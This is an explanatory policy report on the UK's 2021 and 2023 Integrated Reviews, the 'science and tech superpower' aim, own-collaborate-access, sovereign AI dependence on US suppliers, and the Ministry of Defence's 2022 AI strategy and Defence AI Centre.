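# The UK Integrated Review (2021) and its 2023 Refresh: artificial intelligence and the "science and tech superpower" aim

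## The two reviews and the case for science and technology as national power

An integrated review is a British government document that plans defence, diplomacy, development, intelligence, trade and parts of domestic policy together. Officials began work on the first in early 2020, and Boris Johnson's government published it in March 2021 as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (IR2021). The previous comparable exercise was the Strategic Defence and Security Review of 2015. Rishi Sunak's government published an update, *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (IR2023), in March 2023. Neither document is a law or a budget. Ministers presented IR2021 as "handrails" for later policy, meant to steer departments (including some outside the traditional national security community) and to inform future spending reviews, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.

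IR2021 set four objectives for the years to 2025. The first, which also covered cyber power, was to sustain strategic advantage through science and technology (S&T). The others were to shape the open international order of the future, to strengthen security and defence at home and overseas, and to build resilience at home and overseas. Ministers presented S&T as a foundation for the other three and listed their more active approach to it among the changes from earlier policy. Johnson's foreword promised that by 2030 the UK would have secured its status as a "Science and Tech Superpower".

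IR2023 replaces the 2021 review's objectives with four pillars: shape the international environment; deter, defend and compete across all domains; address vulnerabilities through resilience; and generate strategic advantage. S&T now sits in the last pillar but keeps most of its standing, since the UK government described strategic advantage as underpinning the other pillars and S&T as the overriding priority within it. Strategic advantage also took on a wider meaning, the UK's ability to achieve its objectives relative to its competitors, so diplomacy, financial services and the BBC World Service could all contribute. Because the measure is relative, a country can do more science every year and still lose advantage if its rivals speed up faster, and ministers conceded in 2023 that rivals were challenging the UK's position.

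Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the main reason the government updated the review so soon. IR2021 had already named Russia as the most acute threat. IR2023 made that threat the most pressing priority and gave defence an extra £5 billion over two years, mainly for munitions stockpiles and the nuclear enterprise. It also took a harder line on China. In 2021 ministers had called China a systemic challenge while hoping for a positive trade and investment relationship. In 2023 they called it "epoch-defining" and put stronger national security protections ahead of engagement.

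OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the Refresh. The AI passages of IR2021 concern fellowships, research money and ethical adoption. Those of IR2023 mention ChatGPT and Google's Bard by name, put AI among five priority technologies, and announce a task force on foundation models (large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks). The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would coordinate S&T policy. Without ChatGPT, the reasoning in IR2021 seems unlikely to have led to the task force in that month.

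### The argument, premise by premise

Neither document sets out the case for S&T as a formal argument, but the pieces are all in IR2021, and they fit together like this:

1. S&T is an increasingly important measure of national power.
2. The UK is strong in research but loses firms and ideas before they mature.
3. Dependence on non-allied suppliers for critical technology is a serious risk.
4. So the state should treat S&T as a matter of national security.

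In 2021 the UK government expected that the ability to advance and exploit science and technology would bring economic, political and military advantages over the coming decade. Two years later ministers could cite Ukraine as an example, because technology and information warfare had helped it hold back a larger aggressor.

But the war in Ukraine is also evidence against treating science and technology as national power. It brought large-scale land fighting back to Europe, and the extra defence money in IR2023 went mainly to stockpiles and submarines. IR2021 itself warns that cheap drones and improvised explosives may erode the advantages of high-tech forces. There is also an economic objection. *Investment in innovation*, from the University of Cambridge research group Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, shows that the number of UK scientific publications per thousand people rose by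 about 40% between 2007 and 2022, while high-technology goods fell from 8.7% of exports to 6.4%. If scientific output automatically produced power or wealth, the two measures should have risen together.

The best reply is that the premise covers exploiting science and technology as well as advancing them. Nobody in government argued that advancing them was enough, and an army that adapts cheap drones faster than its enemy is exploiting technology. Read this way, the premise holds, but it depends mostly on how well a country exploits science and technology.

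There the government complained that support for early-stage research and development (R&D) often falls away before an idea reaches the market, so innovations and intellectual property sometimes leave the country. Figures from Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy support this for spinouts, the companies that grow out of university research. Since 2012, 80% of stock market flotations by UK spinouts have taken place overseas, mostly on the Nasdaq exchange in the United States. In the early 2000s, 80% were on British exchanges. Of the spinouts sold between 2012 and 2021, American companies bought about 36%, European ones about 24% and British ones about a third.

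The best objection comes from the same group, Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, whose *UK Innovation Report* points out that maturing spinouts move or are sold in most advanced economies, and that a large share end up in the United States. The apparent British failing may therefore be largely due to the pull of American capital and markets, which a UK strategy can do little about. Listing on Nasdaq also doesn't necessarily mean leaving Britain, since a company may keep its laboratory where it was and raise more money than London investors would have put in.

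Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *UK performance in technology scale up* (2025) argues that aggregate figures on early-stage innovation obscure how easily firms relocate when they need new resources to grow. Counts of papers, patents and startups record successes before the stage at which the UK tends to lose them.

Russia's use of energy and food supplies as weapons in 2022 strengthened the third premise. Its weak point is the word "non-allied", because much of the fragmentation that ministers described in 2023 came from friendly governments, for example through the American and European chips acts. The problem is greater in AI. Part of the task force's job was to advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models, but the two products that ministers cited when they announced it came from American companies. The premise is too narrow unless dependence on allies is safe, in which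 case there is little security reason to pursue sovereign capability.

Ministers gave a partial answer in 2023 by setting the goal of "assured access" to each priority technology, whoever owns it. The same idea underlies own-collaborate-access, the IR2021 framework for choosing whether to lead a technology at home, develop it with partners or acquire it from elsewhere. "Assured access" is a better formulation, but it leaves open how much assurance is enough.

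A reader could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The obvious remedies for firms that leave too early are patient capital, visas, procurement and tax, which are all ordinary economic policy. Treating the problem as a security matter mainly adds powers to restrict, and British research depends on openness. Overseas businesses and other organisations abroad fund 15% of the R&D that companies perform in the UK, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy. In 2022 ministers issued 14 final orders under the National Security and Investment Act, which blocked, unwound or set conditions on acquisitions. Each order narrows the choice of buyers or investors for a company that may need one.

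The government replied in principle that rival states already fuse civilian and military technology, so the line between economic and national security had become largely redundant. A stronger, more practical reply is that prime ministers make time for security. After IR2021 the government set up a National Science and Technology Council chaired by the prime minister, and in 2023 the new science secretary received a permanent seat on the National Security Council. The restrictions were also limited, at 14 orders in a year.

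### What would count as a superpower

IR2021's vision for 2030 contains two tests. The UK would remain at least third in the world on "relevant performance measures" for scientific research and innovation, and it would have established a leading edge in critical areas such as AI. Elsewhere in the document, ministers repeated a commitment to raise R&D spending across the economy to 2.4% of GDP by 2027, which serves as a third test.

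The word "remain" is odd, because the UK was not third on one of the best-known measures when the government promised that it would stay third. The same document has a graphic of British strengths that puts the UK fourth in the Global Innovation Index, the annual ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Ministers didn't specify which measures were relevant, and whether the UK ranks third depends almost entirely on that choice.

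WIPO (2025) placed the UK fourth in its innovation index every year from 2020 to 2023, fifth in 2024 and sixth in 2025. The 2025 result had a confidence interval of fifth to eighth, which excludes third place. The index combines a sub-ranking for inputs, such as research spending, with one for outputs, such as patents. The UK was second on outputs in 2023, which would have passed the test, but on inputs it fell from sixth in 2023 to tenth in 2024. Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026) reports that the UK is again sixth in the 2026 edition, which covers 139 economies, behind Switzerland, Sweden, the United States, South Korea and Singapore. The UK ranks higher on WIPO's count of startups built on scientific discoveries. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports 2,133 of them in the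 UK, third after the United States with 12,752 and China with 3,466.

| Measure | UK rank | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Innovation Index, overall | 6th | 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Innovation outputs | 4th | 2025 | WIPO |
| Innovation inputs | 10th | 2025 | WIPO |
| Deep-science startups | 3rd | 2026 | Xinhua |
| Total R&D spending | 6th | 2023 | Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy |
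| Scientific publications | 4th | 2022 | Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy |
| Companies among the top 2,000 R&D investors | 5th | 2024 | Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy |
| Unicorns, by number | 4th | 2025 | Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy |
| Unicorns, by value | 3rd | 2025 | Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy |

Two of the nine rows meet the standard, and both concern young companies, which tend to leave. Even these counts are hard to compare. IR2021 reports 77 UK tech unicorns (startups worth at least $1 billion) and IR2023 reports 122, but the Cambridge count in 2025 was 57. The drop presumably reflects a difference in what was counted rather than the loss of half the UK's unicorns in two years. The Cambridge figure covers only unicorns that are still active, and the earlier totals probably include companies that have since floated, been bought or shrunk.

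The AI test is even harder to apply, because a "leading edge" could mean the best models, the best researchers, the most patents or the fastest adoption. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy ranked the UK in the world's top ten for AI patent applications filed between 2018 and 2022, but a long way behind the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. That isn't a leading edge, though patents are a poor measure of AI because much of the important work is published as papers and code or kept secret.

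Foreign firms seem to own much of the software research done in Britain. According to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, software development makes up 18.5% of the R&D that businesses perform in Britain, but software companies account for only 4% of R&D spending by firms with UK headquarters. The two figures cover different sets of companies, so the comparison is loose. IR2021 left open whether foreign-owned research counts towards a British lead in AI.

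### The spending target that the UK had already met

Even a target set as a share of GDP was hard to score, because the official estimates of business R&D were too low. For years the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had based them on a survey, while the tax authority, HMRC, held separate figures from companies claiming tax relief on their research. Small firms accounted for a growing share of the activity in the tax data, but the survey hardly reached them. In September 2022 the ONS (2022) corrected for this and raised its estimates by £15.0 billion for 2018, £15.6 billion for 2019 and £16.1 billion for 2020. *Business R&D investment is over £15bn a year higher than we thought*, from the employers' group the CBI, gives the 2020 change as a rise from £26.9 billion to £43 billion, which is about 60%. The increase came from counting research that companies were already doing.

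In *UK's surprising R&D stats pose tricky questions*, Flanagan (2022) wrote that policymakers had believed UK R&D spending was stuck at 1.6% or 1.7% of GDP. The economist Josh Martin calculated that on the new figures it had reached 2.4% in 2018. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) estimated 2.7% for 2018 and 2019 and 2.9% for 2020, but warned that these were rough figures because the revision would also change GDP a little. IR2021 therefore committed the UK to reaching 2.4% by 2027, a level it had probably passed three years before the review was published. IR2021 took over the target, which by the CBI's account had had cross-party support since 2017.

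UK spending on R&D reached £79.4 billion in 2024, or 2.71% of GDP, compared with 2.72% the year before, according to the latest figures in the ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026). Businesses performed 70% of it. The ONS gives full accreditation only to figures from 2022 onwards, so comparisons with 2018 are approximate, and the university component for 2024 is still an estimate. Even so, R&D spending as a share of GDP has been flat or slightly down since IR2021. CaSE's *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024* dates the peak to 2020 and describes a decline that is now levelling off.

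Even with the right numbers, 2.4% would have been an odd threshold for a superpower. It was the 2017 average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to WiredGov's *Unfocused UK science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan* (2022). The average has since risen to 2.72%, almost exactly the UK's level, according to NCUB's *UK R&D spending rises to £79.4bn in 2024 but recovery remains fragile*. In 2023 Germany spent 3.13% of GDP, the United States 3.45% and South Korea 4.96%.

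Sunak's foreword to IR2023 was more modest than Johnson's. It described the UK as "a top five nation" in innovation, AI and cyber and as a major international power in science and technology. The innovation claim was accurate in March 2023, when the UK ranked fourth in the WIPO index, but it has been out of date since 2025. The foreword cited no ranking for AI.

IR2023 also pledged £20 billion a year of public spending on R&D by 2024/25. Ministers control public spending, so they can be held to this pledge more easily than to the 2.4% target, which depends mostly on what companies decide to do. IR2023 probably did not cause the increase, because it was not part of a spending review and peers had already listed a significant rise in public R&D funding among the government's commitments the summer before.

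### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the superpower aim in February 2022. It published its report, *Science and technology superpower: more than a slogan?*, on 4 August that year, during a Conservative leadership contest and eight weeks before the ONS revision.

The committee supported the ambition and the funding but criticised delivery. It found the targets unclear and said governments kept abandoning supposedly long-term strategies after a few years, according to Research Professional News' *Otherwise “science superpower” will remain “just an empty slogan”, warns Lords report*. Peers also found no clear overall vision and could not tell who was accountable for what. They urged the next prime minister to appoint a science minister of Cabinet rank, according to Times Higher Education's *UK science strategy ‘unclear and lacks focus’,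 peers warn* (2022).

Witnesses to the Science and Technology Committee disagreed about what the aim meant. Lord Krebs, a committee member, recalled in the Lords in June 2023 that some had said the UK was already a science superpower, while others had called the phrase a meaningless slogan (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Technology Superpower (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate*, 2023). The tests in IR2021 were loose enough that both views were defensible.

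By the time of that debate, the government had done much of what the committee asked. Sunak had created DSIT in February 2023 under a secretary of state with a Cabinet seat. Ministers had also published an S&T Framework of ten strands, from skills to procurement, with about £500 million of new and existing funding for the first projects. It is doubtful how much of this the committee brought about. The government named four parliamentary committees whose reports had informed IR2023. The Lords Science and Technology Committee was not among them, though the government did not claim the list was complete.

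Later events have supported the complaint about constant reorganisation. The government abolished the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which had to answer the Lords report, within seven months of the report's publication. In July 2026 another Whitehall reorganisation ended DSIT's sponsorship of UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency for science.

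## Own, collaborate or access: how the UK chose what to build

No country the size of the UK can lead in every technology, so in IR2021 the UK government also set out a way of choosing. The own-collaborate-access framework has three options:

- Own means that the UK has "leadership and ownership of new developments", all the way from discovery to large-scale manufacture and commercialisation.
- Collaborate means that the UK can offer "unique contributions that allow us to collaborate with others to achieve our goals".
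- Access means that the UK sets out to "acquire critical S&T from elsewhere, through options, deals and relationships".

The government added that owning a technology always involves some collaboration and access. A British chip designer, for instance, will probably use American design software and a Taiwanese factory. Ministers therefore have to decide which parts of a technology to own.

The state's role was mostly indirect. To own a technology, it would improve funding, regulation and incentives for universities and companies. To collaborate, it would pick strategic partners and create the right market conditions. To gain access, it would invest in technology companies, pool money with other countries or buy options, which are rights to acquire something later.

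A technology had to meet two conditions to become a priority. It had to promise large social or economic benefits, or help with a pressing global problem. And either the UK had to be capable of leading in it, or future dependence on "non-allied sources of supply" had to carry unacceptable risks. (The sentence in IR2021 is loose enough that a reader could take these as two separate routes onto the list, but two conditions make more sense of a document about setting priorities.)

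This rule doesn't count dependence on the United States. If the UK can't lead in an important technology and every supplier is American, the technology fails the second condition, however complete the dependence, but it could pass if the suppliers were hostile. Ministers saw little reason to examine dependence on American suppliers in 2021. Johnson's vision for 2030 put no partnership above the one with the United States, and the government was sending a technology envoy to strengthen its ties with Silicon Valley.

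### From more than 50 technologies to five

Two years later, *The UK Science and Technology Framework (March 2023)* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) applied these principles to specific technologies. Officials assessed more than 50 and chose five: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology, which applies engineering methods to the design of living systems. They used eight criteria. Four concerned a technology's use in the environment, health, the digital economy, and national security and defence. The others were international comparison, market potential, threats and resilience, and whether the technology was "foundational", presumably meaning that others build on it. The Framework contains no scores or weights, so outsiders can't tell which criteria were decisive or how close any other technology came to being chosen.

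IR2021 had already used quantum computing, engineering biology and AI as its three case studies for own-collaborate-access. Either the first choices were sound, or the assessment was never likely to overturn them. Semiconductors and telecommunications were added, probably because of worries about supply. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and in 2020 ministers had told British operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

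The National Science and Technology Council was to review the list every year, with a high bar for changing it. In June 2025 the Labour government's Digital and Technologies Sector Plan kept all five technologies on the list, renamed telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies" and added cyber security.

In IR2023 the UK government committed to four goals for each of the five priority technologies: a clear route to assured access, a strong voice in how the world develops and uses the technology, a managed approach to supply-chain risks, and a plan to protect any British lead. Own, collaborate and access are ways of reaching these goals. Setting the goals was useful because a deal that counted as access could still fail to provide assured access if the supplier was free to withdraw. Neither review assigns AI to one of the three options. The AI case study in IR2021 describes an "early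 lead", then mentions a review of the country's needs for the next decade.

### DeepMind and the chip industry

Google DeepMind is a good example of why AI is hard to place in a single category of own, collaborate or access. It started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014. The UK therefore has some of the leadership the government sought in IR2021 without owning the company. "Collaborate" fits better because Google would struggle to replace the contribution of DeepMind's British-based researchers, but the partner is a company that answers to American shareholders and law.

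IR2023's goals are more helpful. Britain has some voice, because DeepMind's London staff and offices come under British law. Assured access is weaker, because the parent company decides who may use the models and supplies much of the money and computing power behind them. Ministers could not have used the National Security and Investment Act to protect the UK's lead, because Google bought DeepMind nearly eight years before the Act took effect. They could examine such a sale today, but an American buyer would raise few worries about non-allied supply. Blocking the sale might also have left the UK owning a much smaller company.

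Ministers made clearer choices on chips. The National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2023 promised up to £1 billion over ten years, compared with about $52 billion in the US CHIPS Act. That was too little to compete seriously in building the most advanced factories, so the strategy instead backed research, chip design and compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and suit uses such as power electronics. In IR2021's terms, the UK would own some specialities, collaborate with allies on supply chains and rely on access for advanced manufacturing.

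Ownership is a problem even in the fields where the UK specialises. Arm, the best-known British chip designer, has its headquarters in Cambridge, but Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2016 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2023.

Newport Wafer Fab, the UK's largest chip factory, shows how the allied test worked. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86% of the factory. An American company, Vishay, completed its purchase in 2024. The government judged Chinese control an unacceptable risk but accepted American control, as the 2021 criterion implies.

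The test works poorly for Taiwan. Taiwan's government is friendly, although the UK has no formal alliance or diplomatic relations with it, and the main danger is that China might blockade or invade the island. A test based on the supplier's identity does not account for this risk, which comes from the location of the factories.

### Battlefield data from Ukraine

The clearest recent example of collaboration is a deal that Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK will be the first international partner to use Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Developers use the platform to train AI models on images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield.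 In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

Three British startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are running pilot projects. The first project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to detect intruders at a defence site using buried fibre-optic cables. In the second, the UK and Ukraine will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

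Under the 2021 definition, the UK should bring something unique to a collaboration, but in this deal the unique contribution is Ukraine's. Other rich countries also have good universities and AI companies, but hardly any have comparable data from a large war, and a country at peace can't produce it. For the UK, the deal is therefore partly a form of access. The security of that access depends on whether British developers may keep and reuse the models they train if relations cool or the war ends. The war was also a bigger reason for the deal than the framework was, since any British government that was arming Ukraine would probably have wanted the data.

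### The United States and the "kill switch"

Four weeks later Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Its aims are to help the two countries' armed forces work together, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, expect British reliance on American technology to continue. They report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", by which an American company or the American government could disable technology on which the UK depends. Some policymakers think the country is tying itself more closely to an ally it can't trust.

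A partner could stop the UK from using a weapon, even one with no off switch, by delaying or refusing components, software updates or munitions when they are needed. Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who now works in the defence industry, called this power a "strategic veto" in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers that reported in March 2026. The UK would then have the weapon but lack the data or permissions to use it. AI is especially exposed because companies usually run their strongest models on their own servers and can end a customer's access almost immediately.

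By July 2026, restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had given the debate about relying on access a real example. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited them when it warned of Britain having its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". According to the newsletter, the American restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ended after twelve days, at a time Washington chose. Although access returned in under two weeks, an interruption of that length could be serious during a war.

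There was also political friction. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the US Embassy warned that Britain's ban on social media for under-16s would burden American firms. It concludes that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looks less and less sensible. If Washington objects to British regulation, it can use its control over technology as a bargaining tool.

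The counterargument is that an army that gives up the best available models accepts a certain loss of quality to avoid a cut-off that may never happen. Several witnesses told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the UK still needs deep cooperation with the United States. One of them, Grace Cassy, an external reviewer for the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, called the US "a hugely important partner" in developing technology. In January 2026 the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, rejected the premise that the UK should be "de-risking" the relationship.

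The nuclear deterrent is a limited precedent for relying on an ally for AI. The UK relies on the United States to maintain its Trident missiles every few years, but the British prime minister alone decides whether to use them. Supporters of the alliance can cite this as proof that a country can depend on an ally and keep control. However, a hosted AI model needs its supplier's server to respond each time it is used, unlike a missile already aboard a submarine.

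Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop AI and other advanced technology without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. That seems right for some systems and doubtful for others, depending largely on how long it takes to replace a supplier. A department that drafts letters with an American model could manage for a month without it, but a unit that finds targets with one could not. The Joint Committee went further and recommended that the UK plan to move away from its heavy dependence on the United States for nuclear and intelligence operations and conventional defence.

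### What "sovereign" came to mean

Official language had already changed by then. The *National Security Strategy 2025*, which the Labour government published that June, made "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities" one of its three pillars. Summarising the strategy for *Security Matters* magazine, Sims describes an aim of reducing "the dependence on others and their ability to coerce". "Others" can include allies, whereas the concern in 2021 had been non-allied suppliers.

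John Bew wrote both the 2021 and 2023 reviews and led production of the 2025 strategy, according to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where he is a visiting fellow. Changes in the world therefore seem a better explanation for the shift than new authorship.

The minister confirmed to the Joint Committee that the government had no agreed, written definition of a sovereign capability, and spoke of skills, capabilities and control over key infrastructure. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute suggested that for AI it could mean being able to develop, host, understand, test and govern systems. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, set a lower minimum of enough scientific understanding to be a smart customer and check supply chains. The Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, thought complete end-to-end sovereignty close to impossible.

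Companies also use the word "sovereign". *OneAdvanced joins UK sovereign AI frontier model push* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a coalition around the British company Cosine. Backers of the planned model call it Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. A buyer would want to know whether "fully sovereign" includes the chips.

These differences affect spending. Shadbolt's version could justify paying for British models and data centres, while Finkelstein's minimum might need only a good team of testers. The Joint Committee found that the vagueness made it harder for companies to plan research and investment.

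Ministers have still spent money on sovereignty. In April 2026 the UK government launched the Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million to back British startups through investment, visas, research funding and access to supercomputers. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the Budget of 28 October included £700 million of AI investment and a British Data Centre Covenant, which gives operators priority connections to the electricity grid in return for creating jobs, supporting local communities and protecting water supplies. The chancellor, John Healey, also wanted sensitive data from public services and the armed forces to stay in Britain.

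Keeping data in Britain doesn't necessarily keep it under British control. A House of Lords Library briefing on data sovereignty quotes the British cloud company Civo on the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities request data held anywhere from providers under US jurisdiction. Civo has an interest in the argument because it sells an alternative to American cloud services, but its legal point is correct. Data in a Welsh data centre run by an American company could still be within reach of an American court.

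The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) asked whether British policy amounted to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It argued that money for computing and research buys only temporary access unless the state also creates demand for British products. Turobov (2025) proposed giving domestic firms a rising share of public AI contracts.

### Two contracts worth £5.1 million

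The government has since tried a modest version of this idea. Under a £180 million procurement scheme, Sovereign AI makes the state an early customer of small British AI companies, which keep the intellectual property they create. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) names Arondite (£3.1 million) and Doubleword (£2 million over 18 months) as the first two winners, announced on 2 December.

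Arondite makes Cobalt, software that already links sensors, autonomous vehicles and data feeds for British commandos (Ministry of Defence, *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite*, 2026). A new contract, part of an effort led by Taskforce RAID to bring AI into the Ministry of Defence quickly, will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The connecting software counts as "own" because it belongs to a British company, while the models count as "access" because they can come from anywhere. If an American supplier withdrew its model, the forces could switch to another, provided they had already tested one and it was good enough for the task.

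Doubleword will provide the government with open-weight models on infrastructure in the UK. Developers of such models publish the trained parameters so that others can download and run them. Here too a British company owns the software that runs the models, while the models fall under "access". This access is unusually secure because a developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's machine, though it can stop releasing new versions. Doubleword also aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If it succeeds, the contract will pay for itself once the government has used output that would have cost £4 million at the old price.

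Neither contract ends the UK's dependence on foreign technology. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer on which Doubleword did earlier work, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Some leading open-weight models are Chinese, so using them again raises the problem of relying on a non-allied supplier. China couldn't withdraw a downloaded model, but a witness told the Joint Committee that DeepSeek, a Chinese system, shows how state-controlled AI can embed biases that serve geopolitical interests. The government would need to test for such biases before relying on a Chinese model.

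The two awards are also small, using less than 3% of the scheme's budget. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) gives an estimate of £8 billion for British government contracts with large American technology companies, more than 1,500 times as much as the two awards. That estimate covers far more than AI, so the comparison only conveys the scale. For a small company, having the government as a customer may matter more than the size of the award, though Arondite was already selling to the Royal Navy. The companies keep their intellectual property, so a foreign buyer could still acquire it by buying the company, unless ministers used their powers to intervene.

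Both contracts closely follow own-collaborate-access, but the government presented them as sovereign AI. The older phrase seems to have fallen out of use without any formal decision to drop it. Officials used it "as a guide" in the March 2023 Framework, which DSIT has since replaced with a newer version. By 2026 witnesses to the Joint Committee were asking for something similar. ADS Group, which represents defence companies, complained that the 2025 strategy didn't distinguish capabilities the UK would own from those it would reach through partners. Crawford wanted a framework separating technologies that need assured national control from those where dependence is acceptable, with allies included in the test. The committee recommended that ministers rank the technologies they want and state the level of sovereignty each requires, which neither IR2021 nor IR2023 does.

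## AI in defence: the 2022 strategy and the Defence AI Centre

Of the AI decisions that followed IR2021, those in defence look most like direct results of it. In the review, ministers promised at least £6.6 billion for defence R&D over four years. They also planned a defence AI strategy and a centre to speed up the armed forces' use of AI, according to Army Technology's *What's in the Integrated Review for Defence*. Both arrived in 2022. On its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* web page, the Ministry of Defence still credits the review with establishing the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), and dates the centre's creation to 2021 and its first operations to 2022.

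Johnson (2020), in *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, told MPs on 19 November 2020 that the government would set up "a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence", four months before IR2021 came out. He presented the announcement as part of the review's "first outcome", along with an extra £24.1 billion for defence over four years. The centre can therefore be credited to the review process that officials began in early 2020, but the published document only confirmed a decision that the prime minister had already made.

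The Ministry of Defence would probably have set up an AI centre without the review. In 2018 it had named AI and autonomy as forces changing warfare and created a Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. The United States opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that year, and British forces tend to follow American ones in such matters. The review's main contribution was probably a multi-year budget and a public promise. Johnson's statement included only an extra £1.5 billion for military R&D, which suggests that most of the £6.6 billion was already in the ministry's plans, and neither sum was specifically for AI.

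Six days after IR2021, the ministry published a Defence Command Paper setting out plans for the armed forces based on the review. Its warning that future conflicts might be decided by the speed and efficacy of each side's AI has often been repeated since.

### The strategy's four objectives

The Ministry of Defence published the plan, its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in June 2022. Its vision is for the UK to have the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". The words "for our size" make this a more modest aim than becoming a superpower, but it is no easier to check, because nobody ranks defence ministries by their AI performance relative to their size.

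The first of the four objectives was to make defence "AI ready". The second was to adopt AI "at pace and scale", which meant rolling out mature techniques such as machine learning for data analysis ("AI Now") while paying for more advanced research ("AI Next"). The third was to strengthen British defence AI companies by explaining what the ministry wanted to buy and making it easier for them to sell to the ministry. The fourth was to shape AI development worldwide in favour of security and democratic values.

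Much of the work predated the strategy. More than 200 AI-related R&D programmes were already under way when it came out. In May 2021, two months after IR2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used AI on a British Army operation for the first time, during Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia. A machine-learning system processed information about terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The ministry said it cut planning time significantly and produced results at least as good as the human team's. Engineers must have begun building the system well before the review appeared.

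### What "AI ready" requires

Each part of defence had to answer five sets of questions to judge its readiness. Had it worked out where AI was the right solution? Did it have the culture, skills and policies to act quickly on what AI produced? Did it have accessible, structured data, and was it still collecting more? Did it have enough computing power in the cloud and on devices in the field? Did it have suitable models that it could test, deploy and update fast enough?

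The ministry planned a framework setting out which AI skills each organisation needed, a head of profession for AI specialists, and possibly extra pay for them. It would make a basic understanding of AI compulsory for senior leaders. It also proposed licensing military AI operators where appropriate and re-certifying them regularly, much as it does with vehicle drivers. The policy work included removing rules that hindered recruitment or stopped leaders from trying new tools.

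Few of these promises had deadlines. The ministry was due to provide cloud hosting for material classified as Secret by the end of 2022, but it missed that date. The strategy also gave every major part of defence six months to respond with its own AI plan. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full one, while the Navy had an adoption "roadmap" that it kept private. In the 2023 update to the Command Paper, the ministry said it would set ambitious targets for AI readiness by 2025. Readiness is hard to target because a headquarters that was ready for the image-recognition software of 2022 could be unprepared for the language models of 2025.

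### A centre without a building

The DAIC has three functions. As a champion it promotes the understanding and use of AI across defence, as an enabler it supplies common services and expertise to units that lack their own, and as an innovator it develops projects and tries to expand the ones that work. It is a "federated" organisation, with a core team drawn from the ministry's digital, equipment and science branches. Ministers had first described it quite differently, as "a new agency", in *Integrated Review*, a short UK government film promoting the defence plans.

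The DAIC's first chief was Air Commodore David Rowland, according to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022). An air commodore is a one-star officer, the lowest of the star ranks, with little power to direct the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The centre's web page lists no budget or staff numbers. In 2024, industry witnesses questioned by MPs were not sure where the DAIC was or whether it had premises.

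The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes one of the DAIC's more useful projects, which it built with the British company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Suppliers run their models on a secure platform against defence tasks, so officials can compare performance instead of sales presentations. The centre has also published a playbook of possible military uses and organised a hackathon with robot dogs. A separate research centre, which the ministry's laboratory Dstl runs with the Alan Turing Institute, works on more basic problems.

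### Principles for the use of force

With the strategy, the ministry published a companion policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It contains five ethical principles:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life.
- Responsibility: identifiable humans must be accountable for what the system does, with clear means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
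- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them.
- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

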